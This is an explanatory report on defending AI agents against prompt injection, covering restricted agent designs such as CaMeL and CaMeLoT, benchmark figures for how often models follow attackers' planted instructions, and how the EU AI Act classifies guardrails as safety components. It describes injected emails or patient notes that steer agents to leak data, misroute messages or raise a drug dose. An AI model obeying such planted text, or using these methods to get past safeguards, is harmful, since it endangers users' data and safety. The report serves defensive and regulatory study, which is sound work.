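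Permissions help less when the task itself needs a dangerous tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email, which an attacker can use to send out confidential data in a message that looks normal. Allowing messages only to addresses inside the company would stop a direct leak to an outsider, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a false message to a colleague can also do damage. Similarly, they note that even if a file assistant can only search for files and move them, an attacker might get it to find confidential documents and put them in a public folder.

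Another common safeguard is to have the user approve each sensitive action. This isn't much of a burden with an email assistant, because the user asked for the message and probably wants to read it before it is sent. Checking a long message is far more awkward on a smartwatch or through a voice interface. With an assistant that runs technical commands, many users would not understand what they were approving.

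Software can guarantee that nothing is sent without the user's approval, but the user may still not notice what is wrong. People who have to confirm dozens of actions get tired and approve things they shouldn't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even an attentive user can miss data that an attacker has hidden in an ordinary-looking message. Confirmation is therefore most useful for rare actions with obvious effects, such as deleting a folder, and least useful for long texts.

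### Separating the plan from the emails

A stronger approach is to assume that malicious text may hijack a model, and to arrange the system so that a hijacked model can do little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once a model has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They do not think that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so they propose six designs for agents with narrower abilities. The table applies these designs to the email assistant.

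| Design | Restriction | What a malicious email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model does not read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it opens any email | Alter whatever the plan left open, such as a message's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only, say, yes or no | Falsify the answer about that email |
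| Dual model | A model without tools reads the emails, and the planner never sees their contents | Corrupt the text or data that the planner passes on |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, which then handles the emails | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Not addressed, since this design guards against malicious text in the request |

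Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Under the second design, the model would plan two actions before reading any calendar entries: read today's calendar, then send an email to the boss's address. A malicious entry can still change what the email says, but it cannot add a third action or change the recipient, because the plan is already fixed.

How much these designs reduce an assistant's usefulness depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because the sequence of actions should rarely depend on what is in the emails. The plan still needs some flexibility. If the user wants to tell her regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant doesn't know at the start how many messages it will send or to whom. A file assistant may have to see the result of one command before it can choose the next, and a fixed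 plan prevents that. An agent that answers questions from a database can no longer look at its results and decide whether it needs another query. These are judgements about ten case studies, and the paper doesn't measure how many tasks would fail.

### CaMeL

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the dual-model design with a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

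Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her inbox and tell him that the meeting is at three. A privileged model sees her request but none of the emails. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
emails  = read_inbox()
address = quarantined_model("find Bob's address", emails)
send_message(address, "The meeting is at three")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the emails and tags them with their source and the people who may read them. A second, quarantined model reads the emails and returns an address. This model has no tools, so hidden instructions that take it over cannot make it send or delete anything. The interpreter stores the address with a tag showing that it came from untrusted text, and the privileged model can use the address in its program without seeing it.

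Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or blocks the call. For example, a policy might block messages to any address that came from an email. That would stop an attacker who had planted his own address in the inbox under Bob's name from receiving a message meant for Bob.

The same policy would also block the message when the address really is Bob's, because the tag records only where the address came from and not whether it is correct. The operator must either block the message, ask the user to check the address, or accept some risk. Much of the drop in completed tasks under such designs comes from cases like this.

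Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes the performance as comparable and reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in the benchmark. The loss of seven percentage points is small enough to accept for an assistant that handles confidential email, but it could be larger for work that is harder to plan in advance, such as fixing software.

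The guarantee also has limits. Emails cannot add a tool call to the program, so if the program contains no command to delete files, no email can get a file deleted. But an email can make the quarantined model return a wrong address or a misleading summary, and then only the policies can prevent harm. If the address is the attacker's and the operator forgot to write a policy about recipients, the message goes to the attacker. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it does not give the same protection against malicious text that the user has pasted into the request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to analyse a program in advance and prove strong claims about where its data can go.

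Nikolaou and colleagues attempt some of that analysis. CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so a long task can fail at the last step, after the operator has paid for all the earlier ones. Their example is a security team whose rules require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the agent's plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL detects this only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer.

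CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of all the steps it could take, and checks the map against formal rules before any tool runs. One of the rules, for an agent that can make payments, is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step of every possible run", and "tainted" means that a value came from an untrusted source or was calculated from one. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted text. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker lists the steps that lead to the violation, and the planning model uses that list to write a better plan. For the security team, that could mean adding the missing request for approval. To be cautious, the checker treats loops as running any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans.

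A designer can combine the two kinds of defence. In the email assistant, CaMeL could keep a stranger's text from triggering a deletion, while a detector lowered the chance of a false summary. With a design like CaMeL, an engineer can read the program and the policies to find out which actions are impossible. But the success rate of a detector or a trained model has to be measured by testing, and it depends heavily on who attacked and how many times they tried.

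### How often attacks succeed

The broadest comparison of models comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public prompt-injection competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one competition, which involved researchers from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Gray Swan turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

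Claude Fable 5.1 followed the attacker's instructions in 0.1% of cases after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. Claude Opus 5 did so in 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% of cases. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, so they are more independent than a developer's own, but Anthropic helped create the benchmark and chose how to report the results. The Claude models ran without their special safeguards against prompt injection, while the other companies' models may have had some.

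Even for a single model, the figure changes with the test. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported its rate after fifteen attempts as 2.0%. By September it was 4.8%, probably because the benchmark had since gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a system look safer than it is, so Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. The results for Fable 5.1 vary widely.

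| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

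The coding figures tend to overstate the risk, because Shade was scored on the same 40 scenarios it had practised on, whereas a real attacker usually can't rehearse against a copy of the target. The browser figures tend to understate it. Professional testers developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the newer ones. A result of zero shows that the safeguards stop these attacks, but attacks written for Fable 5.1 might do better.

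In coding, the detectors stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They made no difference in the screen-control test, but only two attempts in 2,800 had succeeded there without them, a large improvement on earlier models. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a screen. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted every attempt. But 7.03% of Shade's attempts in coding succeeded against a later model, Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat, so the earlier perfect score didn't mean the problem in coding was solved.

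The coding results also show a conflict between two guardrails. Fable 5.1 has a filter against cybersecurity misuse, and when the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack involved a request it answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none led to a breach. The filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. An operator who tests a model without its filters, or a filter without its model, can therefore misjudge how safe the combination is.

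Newer and larger models are not always safer. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, let through 0.3% of the earlier attacker's attempts in coding when it reasoned before answering, far fewer than Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

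### Why the number of attempts matters

The calculation for repeated attempts on a filter applies to prompt injection too. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An email assistant is especially exposed to repeated attempts because anyone can easily send its user many messages.

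Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates often grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time after ten and 99% after a hundred. Fable 5.1 with its safeguards shows the same pattern in the easier coding test. At 2.05% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would breach a scenario 98% of the time, but the attacker breached only 18 of the 40 scenarios.

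The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of an assistant's tasks are completely safe, and each attack on any of the others works 2% of the time. The average success rate is then 1% per attempt. If every task had that rate, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts on the same task. In this example, the chance is about 43% for a task chosen at random, but about 87% for a task in the vulnerable half.

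If an attacker sends the same email to a thousand people whose assistants run the same model with the same settings, and it hijacks one assistant, it may well hijack most of the others. An average success rate of 0.1% could then mean that nearly all malicious emails fail against every user, but a rare one works on almost everyone who receives it.

Operators can also limit the number of attempts. Anthropic points out that each failed attack raises the chance of detection, provided that somebody checks the alerts and blocks the sender. The number of attempts matters much less if operators limit the assistant's permissions. An assistant with no access to the delete command while it summarises an inbox cannot delete a file, however many malicious emails it reads, unless the software that enforces the limit has a bug.

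## What the AI Act means by a safety component

Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, any part of a product or AI system is a safety component if it meets either of two tests. The definition contains no error rates and no list of technologies, so a filter that misses one in a thousand harmful messages can have the same status as one that misses half of them.

A component meets the purpose test if it has a safety function, meaning it is intended to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. It meets the failure test if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", whatever its purpose. Meeting either test makes it a safety component, but an AI system is high-risk only if further conditions are met.

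A chatbot is an AI system, so its filters can be safety components even if they are not part of a physical product. The Act does not define "component", but a filter that runs as a separate program clearly counts as one. Refusals trained into a model are harder to classify because they come from the same weights as every other answer. A court might treat the whole model as the component, and the failure test would then cover everything the model does. It might instead decide that a trained tendency to refuse is not a component.

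### What the AI Omnibus added

Both tests were already in the Act of 2024, but "safety function" was not defined. In recital 7 of the AI Omnibus, EU lawmakers explain that the old wording left providers unable to tell whether their systems qualified. They also feared that it would make more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. The new definition ties the safety function to the intended purpose, which the provider determines. According to the recital, an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a product covered by EU safety legislation.

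The AI Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which concern what counts as a safety component. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

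Without Article 6(1b), the exclusion could have gone too far. For example, software that decides when a lift's doors close may be there only to make the lift efficient, but it can still injure someone. Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) mostly confirm what Article 3(14) already provides. They are mainly useful to companies that want to be sure their AI falls outside the definition, such as those whose AI recommends music or schedules heating.

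Article 3(14) protects property as well as people, whereas Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". Suppose AI in a washing machine sets the water level to save energy, and a malfunction could flood the flat below but is very unlikely to hurt anyone. This AI meets the failure test in Article 3(14) because its malfunction could endanger property. On a narrow reading, Article 6(1a) still excludes it as an efficiency function, and Article 6(1b) does not reverse the exclusion. On a wider reading, Article 3(14) makes danger to property a safety matter, so the AI's function is not "non-safety related" and the exclusion does not apply.

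Safety in Article 6(1b) seems better read as covering property as well as persons. The provision does not limit safety to persons, and recital 7 describes the target as AI that could harm persons or property. But in the same amendment, lawmakers wrote "persons or property" twice in Article 3(14) and left it out of Article 6(1b), so a manufacturer would have a respectable argument that Article 6(1b) covers only persons.

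With guardrails, the more common question about property will be whether it includes data. A filter that stops an AI agent from deleting a company's files has a safety function if those files are property, but the definition does not settle whether they are.

### Dates and draft guidelines

The amended definition already applies. Article 3 is in Chapter I, which has applied since 2 February 2025, and the new wording took effect with the AI Omnibus on 27 July 2026. Article 6, like the other postponed high-risk rules, will apply from December 2027 for Annex III and from August 2028 for regulated products, as the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms.

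The new paragraphs of Article 6 apply to regulated products from 2028, the only date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. They should apply from December 2027 to systems covered by Annex III's entry on critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, because that entry also uses the term "safety component" and Article 6(1a) applies for the purposes of the whole Act. The delay makes little practical difference, because the high-risk duties that depend on whether a system is a safety component start on the same dates.

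The most detailed interpretation of the definition is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Companies could comment until 23 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The compliance vendor Secure Privacy's guide, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The draft still appears to be the latest text, since Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), which covers the Commission's work on the Act up to 24 November, mentions no final version.

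Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft quotes Article 3(14) as it stood before the amendment, but its explanation of a safety function matches the new legal definition almost word for word. This is probably because Parliament and Council had reached a provisional agreement on the amendment twelve days before the draft came out. The Commission's view of the purpose test is therefore now largely law, while much of what it wrote about the failure test remains its own opinion.

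### How to tell what a guardrail is for

Under Article 3(12), an AI system's intended purpose is the use that its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales and promotional material, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission says that a line in the terms of service ruling out high-risk uses does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. It says any limit on use has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the material. The Commission was writing about high-risk uses in general, but a safety function also depends on intended purpose, so the same approach should apply.

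The European Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting situations that may lead to physical harm, preventing a machine from starting when it behaves abnormally, triggering a safe stop, and supervising another system that has a safety function. Anthropic's classifiers for preventing help with chemical and biological weapons would easily meet this standard, as would their first-stage probe, even though it does not block any requests by itself.

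Many developers buy their filters from a vendor. The vendor may describe its product as general text classification, while a chatbot developer advertises the same filter as protection for people in crisis. A filter that runs on the vendor's servers can still meet the definition, because the draft also covers AI supplied as an add-on or a remote service. It is less clear whether the vendor's or the developer's description counts. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This suggests that the chatbot developer's advertising would count, at least in those cases.

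### What counts as a dangerous failure

The Commission interprets failure broadly, to include false negatives and false positives, loss of service, gradual decline in performance, delays, and errors caused by unexpected input. On this view every filter fails regularly. The filter in the earlier example, which caught 95% of harmful prompts, missed 50 in every thousand, and those misses count as failures even though its developer expected them. Whether a filter meets the failure test therefore depends almost entirely on whether its errors endanger anyone.

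The legal wording does not make clear how likely the danger must be. Under Article 3(14) the failure "endangers" people or property, and under Article 6(1b) it "would endanger" health and safety. The Commission uses the weaker "could endanger", but adds that a purely theoretical possibility is not enough. A filter whose errors injure one user in ten million might meet the Commission's wording but not that of Article 6(1b).

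The Commission takes endangerment to mean an increase in hazard. The draft treats a component as dangerous if it leaves a product in an unsafe state or prevents a protective response, and a filter that misses a warning sign can do both. This largely answers an objection that a filter's provider could raise, that a missed message does not increase the hazard because the danger came from the model or the user and the filter only failed to remove it.

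Harm to health includes illness, injury, chronic disease and mental harm, such as psychological trauma that significantly impairs someone's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. Reputational damage, purely financial loss, slightly worse service and inconvenience do not count. In a gas boiler, for example, AI that adjusts combustion to save fuel is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst result of a malfunction is a cold room or a higher bill.

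The same approach applies to defences against prompt injection. The Commission accepts that a cybersecurity component can meet the failure test if its failure could endanger people or property. The Act's preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, but only for critical infrastructure. A detector that protects an office email assistant would usually fall outside the definition, because its failure would likely cause a data leak or a financial loss. If the assistant could also change the settings of a hospital's infusion pumps, the same detector would probably be a safety component.

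The failure test depends on the whole product, because other safeguards can stop a failure from causing harm. If a robot has a mechanical speed limit, for example, an error in its software filter may not be able to hurt anyone. The Commission names the system's architecture and an analysis of its possible failures as the key evidence. Under the purpose test, a backup filter that is almost never needed still has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent injury, regardless of the product's other safeguards.

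### Six guardrails under the two tests

Most of the Commission's examples are machines, and none is a chatbot's filter. The answers in the table are therefore interpretations of the text, and a court could disagree with several of them.

| Guardrail | Purpose test | Failure test | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm filter in a companion chatbot | Met if the provider presents it as protection | Probably met | Probably |
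| Hate-speech filter | Usually not met | Usually not met | Usually not |
| Filter against leaks of personal data | Usually not met | Depends on the data | Usually not |
| Topic limiter in a shop's chatbot | Usually not met | Depends on the shop | Usually not |
| Gate on a language model's commands to a robot | Met if it protects people | Met unless other safeguards prevent injury | Yes, in most designs |
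| Keyword list | Depends on its use | Depends on its use | Possibly, but not an AI system |

#### A self-harm filter in a companion chatbot

Suppose the developer of a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or romance, adds a filter that recognises signs of suicidal intent, stops the model from encouraging suicide and displays a helpline number. If the developer presents the filter as protection for vulnerable users, it meets the purpose test because it detects a situation that may lead to physical harm.

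A filter against milder psychological harm, such as one intended to stop the chatbot from making a user's depression worse, should also have a safety function. The Commission mentions only physical harm in its list of safety functions and discusses mental harm only under the failure test. But Article 3(14) uses the word "health" in both tests, and there is no obvious reason for it to have a narrower meaning in one than in the other.

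The failure test is more open to dispute. Errors are common. In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, Microsoft's service failed to detect one self-harm prompt in ten. After such an error, the chatbot might agree with a user who writes that nobody would miss him. A false positive could also do harm by cutting off someone who was asking for help.

The developer could reply that the user's decision comes between the filter's error and the injury. Article 3(14) does not exclude such indirect harm, but the Commission's draft contains no close precedent for it. Its examples of dangerous failures are a lift door, a car that steers unexpectedly and a crop sprayer, all of which injure people directly.

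The developer might also argue that the model would have refused to encourage suicide without the filter, so a filter failure adds little danger. It would need evidence, because the filter and the model may both miss the same message. Models also tend to give fewer safe answers as a harmful conversation goes on, and people have long conversations with companion chatbots. The filter probably meets the failure test, but a developer with good test results for the unfiltered model would have a credible argument that it does not.

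#### A hate-speech filter

A hate-speech filter usually serves to keep abuse off a service, protect the operator's reputation or comply with the law, not to prevent risks to health and safety. The definition in Article 3(14) does not mention fundamental rights, so a filter does not fall within it merely because it protects dignity or equality. One passage of the European Commission's draft guidelines could suggest otherwise, because it excludes only interests that go beyond "health, safety and fundamental rights", but non-binding guidelines cannot add fundamental rights to the definition.

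Whether hate speech endangers health depends on the setting. A single insult will rarely cause the kind of trauma the Commission describes. Sustained abuse of one person might, and so might a chatbot that tells a group of angry users where to find someone they hate. A filter that a provider designs to detect incitement to violence probably meets the purpose test.

Many commercial filters, including Microsoft's, check for both hate speech and self-harm. Article 6(1a) excludes only systems "solely" used for non-safety purposes, so if a developer relies on the self-harm category to protect users, the filter is not excluded just because it also detects hate speech. Splitting the filter into separate programs might not change this. In *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, the law firm Gowling WLG interprets the draft to mean that authorities may assess connected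 AI systems as one.

#### A filter against leaks of personal data

A filter that removes names, addresses, card numbers and similar details from a chatbot's answers is meant to protect privacy, which the AI Act treats as a fundamental right and not as a matter of health or safety. The filter doesn't clearly fit any of the categories in Article 6(1a), but an AI system that meets neither test in Article 3(14) is outside the definition of a safety component whether or not Article 6(1a) mentions it.

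If an online shop's assistant reveals a customer's card number, the loss is purely financial. If it reveals her purchases, she may be embarrassed. Neither result counts as endangerment, although both may break other laws.

By contrast, if an assistant for a women's refuge gives a resident's address to a violent former partner, she could be killed, and the developer can easily foresee this. The filter there meets the failure test, and probably the purpose test as well, since the developer would have installed it partly to prevent such disclosures. Many cases between the shop and the refuge are uncertain. For example, a hospital's assistant that leaks a psychiatric diagnosis could cause serious mental harm to some patients and none to others, and the Commission gives no guidance on how likely such harm must be.

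#### A topic limiter in a shop's chatbot

A furniture shop may use a topic limiter to keep its chatbot talking only about furniture. The limiter saves money and stops the chatbot from discussing politics under the shop's name. These are matters of service efficiency and user assistance, so under Article 6(1a) the limiter is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. If it fails, the chatbot answers off-topic requests, such as homework questions, which is a minor annoyance.

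In the online pharmacy, the same limiter might stop the assistant from advising on doses and send questions about overdoses to an emergency line. If it fails, the assistant may tell a customer that a dangerous number of sleeping tablets is safe. Article 6(1b) therefore makes the limiter a safety component, even if the software company describes it as keeping customers on topic. The limiters in the two shops differ in the same way as the two systems in the gas boiler. A company that sells one limiter to both shops cannot classify it without knowing where each buyer will use it.

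The pharmacy could instead put the limit in the system prompt. A few sentences of instructions are not an AI system, and it is doubtful that they are a component. They may have the same function as the separate program, so whether the limit counts as a safety component could depend on how the developer builds it as well as on what it does.

#### A gate on commands to a robot

Suppose a warehouse worker tells a robot to bring her a box. A language model turns her request into a series of movements, and a second AI system checks each one against camera images and blocks it if the arm could hit someone. This is the clearest of the six cases. The Commission's examples include a vision system that detects people near a robot and stops or slows it, when the system's purpose is to prevent injury.

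The gate also meets the failure test, because missing a danger can directly injure the worker. A false alarm may be dangerous too, for example if the arm stops suddenly and drops a heavy load.

A different gate might check only whether the commands are in the right format, so that the robot doesn't stall. Its purpose is reliability, and Article 6(1a) would exclude it if errors led only to lost time. But if a badly formed command could make the arm swing at full speed, and no sensor or mechanical limit would stop it, the gate would be a safety component under Article 6(1b). The manufacturer would have to determine from its engineering analysis which case applies.

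#### A keyword list

A component can meet the definition in Article 3(14) without being an AI system. A fixed list that blocks messages containing words such as "overdose" can have a safety function, and its failure can endanger someone. But the high-risk category covers only AI systems. The European Commission points out that an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, which much ordinary software does not do. A program that only matches text against a list written by people does not make such inferences.

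The list can therefore be a safety component of the chatbot without being a high-risk AI system itself. Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) don't apply to it because they concern only AI systems.

This gives developers an incentive to replace a good classifier with a poor list of words, because they would then no longer have a safety component that is itself an AI system. The advantage may be small, though, because the language model being filtered is still an AI system. If the model is part of a regulated product and its bad answers could injure someone, the model may itself meet the failure test, and a weak list would make that more likely.

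### Avoiding the label by redescribing the purpose

One objection to the purpose test is that the provider writes the documents used as evidence. The developer of the companion chatbot could delete every reference to suicide from its documents and call the filter a "conversation quality" feature. The Commission rates the provider's control over the purpose test as high.

The developer would have to do this consistently and would lose a selling point. It could no longer tell parents that the app protects teenagers in distress, because advertising is part of the evidence of purpose. What the system is "used" for also matters under Article 6(1a), and a filter that displays helpline numbers to suicidal users is hard to present as quality control. Renaming the filter could also complicate the developer's position after an accident, since the Product Liability Directive has a separate rule for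 products whose purpose is to prevent damage.

The main answer to the objection is that the failure test applies whatever the provider calls the component. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the test covers systems that at first sight have nothing to do with safety. Renaming a filter therefore makes no difference if users are likely to come to serious harm when it misses a message. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, by the law firm William Fry, stresses instead that the Commission has resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk category broadly. Both are right about the draft, since the test applies regardless of labels but excludes products whose failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills.

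Enforcement is weaker because the provider makes the first assessment of its own system, and authorities supervise it. A company that has renamed its filter will also write the analysis of what happens when the filter fails, and may cite the model's trained refusals to show that little would happen. To check this, an authority would need test results for the chatbot with the filter switched off.

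Whether a guardrail is a safety component can still depend on how the developer describes it, if it is meant to protect people but does no clear harm when it fails. Suppose a chatbot adds a link to a counselling service whenever a user seems sad. The feature has a safety function if the developer describes it as suicide prevention. If the developer calls it a convenience, it can qualify only under the failure test, and it would be difficult to prove that a missing link had put anyone in greater danger.

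## When a guardrail makes an AI system high-risk

A guardrail can be a safety component without being high-risk. The definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) of the AI Act covers components of any product or AI system, but only two provisions make safety components high-risk: Article 6(1), for products under EU safety legislation, and Annex III, point 2, for critical infrastructure. An ordinary website chatbot falls under neither.

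| | Regulated products | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 6(1) and Annex I | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 2 |
| Further condition | The product needs a third-party assessment | A designated critical entity uses the system, according to the draft guidelines |
| Components solely for cybersecurity | Can qualify | Excluded by recital 55 |
| Exemption for minor tasks | None | Article 6(3) |
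| Duties start | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

Under both provisions, the high-risk system is the AI that serves as the safety component. If a toy contains an AI filter against dangerous advice and a separate AI system that recommends music, the filter can be high-risk while the music system is not. The language model behind the filter may also be high-risk, but only if its own errors could hurt someone.

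### Products that need an outside assessment

The first of Article 6(1)'s two conditions is that the AI system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product. These laws cover products such as toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. The European Commission treats the list in Annex I as exhaustive and points out that the AI Act does not extend any of these laws to new products. A chatbot that is neither a covered product nor a safety component of one falls outside Article 6(1), even if its answers are dangerous.

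The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment. In a conformity assessment, the manufacturer shows that its product meets the legal requirements. Manufacturers of simple, low-risk products can usually do this alone. For riskier products, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must examine the design, the production or both.

Some products need an outside assessment for reasons unrelated to safety. Under Article 6(1c), which the AI Omnibus added, such an assessment does not count towards classifying an AI system as high-risk. Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot into a smart speaker. The speaker is radio equipment, and a notified body may have to check how it uses the radio spectrum. That check does not make the chatbot's self-harm filter high-risk, because this kind of radio interference does not affect anyone's health. A check required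 only to protect privacy should not count either, since Article 6(1c) mentions radio spectrum and interference only as examples. The Commission notes that manufacturers can assess the safety of radio equipment themselves. The filter therefore falls outside Article 6(1), even though it is part of a regulated physical product.

Some laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment. A toy company, for example, can do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. (Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.) The Commission still treats such a toy as one that "requires" an outside assessment. It reasons that the compulsory standards replace outside scrutiny, and that a manufacturer cannot change the risk class of its AI by choosing a different procedure. Lawmakers took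 the same position in the preamble to the Toy Safety Regulation of 2025.

The AI Omnibus supports the Commission's view. The amended Article 43(3) lets manufacturers keep the standards option when their product contains high-risk AI, which would make no sense if using the option stopped the AI from being high-risk. But they must now also apply harmonised standards, or common specifications set by the Commission, that cover all the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act.

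Those standards are late. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, on quality management, which the Act covers in a different section. If the rest are not ready by August 2028 and there are no common specifications, a toy company with a high-risk filter will need a notified body.

### What changed for machinery

For products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, Article 6(1) still determines which AI is high-risk, but most of the Act does not apply, and the requirements have to come from that sector's own legislation.

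The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect those in the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

A gate that checks a language model's commands to a warehouse robot can still be high-risk if the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment or the equivalent use of standards. But most of the manufacturer's duties will come from machinery law. The Commission's draft guidelines still describe how the original Act treated machinery.

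### Critical infrastructure

Annex III, point 2, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It applies to these systems whether or not they require outside assessment. According to Recital 55, they are listed because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic activity.

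The European Commission interprets the entry narrowly. It counts only systems meant for organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. A filter that is covered in a large heating company's control room might therefore not be covered in a small company's. The system must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure through one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop. An AI fire alarm in a cloud data centre qualifies, but a system that forecasts electricity demand does not.

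The list of six functions is hard to reconcile with the failure test in Article 3(14), which applies whatever a component's function is. For example, the draft excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in the grid, while accepting that the system's errors can affect the grid's stability. The Commission reasons that these errors have no direct link to harm. That may be right when a person supervises the forecast, but the list cannot exclude a system whose failure would endanger people.

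The narrow interpretation could still prevail in practice for some years. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A guardrail that prevents physical harm is unlikely to qualify for this exemption. The Commission denies it to the data centre's fire alarm because the alarm prevents physical harm.

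### Prompt-injection detectors and the cybersecurity exclusion

Under Recital 55 of the AI Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not qualify as safety components, but the European Commission applies this exclusion only to critical infrastructure. A detector in a regulated product can therefore still qualify as a safety component.

Suppose an infusion pump has a built-in assistant that reads a patient's notes and adjusts the dose. Someone hides an instruction in the notes telling the assistant to increase the dose tenfold, and an AI detector screens for such instructions. The detector is high-risk because the pump is a medical device that a notified body must assess, and a missed instruction could kill the patient. A detector that prevents an equally deadly action in a power grid would fall under the exclusion if cybersecurity is its only purpose.

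This is odd, because an attack on the grid could hurt far more people than an attack on one pump. The exclusion may be justified because operators of critical infrastructure already have duties under EU cybersecurity law. But its legal basis is weak. A recital helps interpret a law's articles but cannot override them, and Article 6(1b) makes no exception for cybersecurity. A court could therefore hold that a detector qualifies whenever its failure would endanger people.

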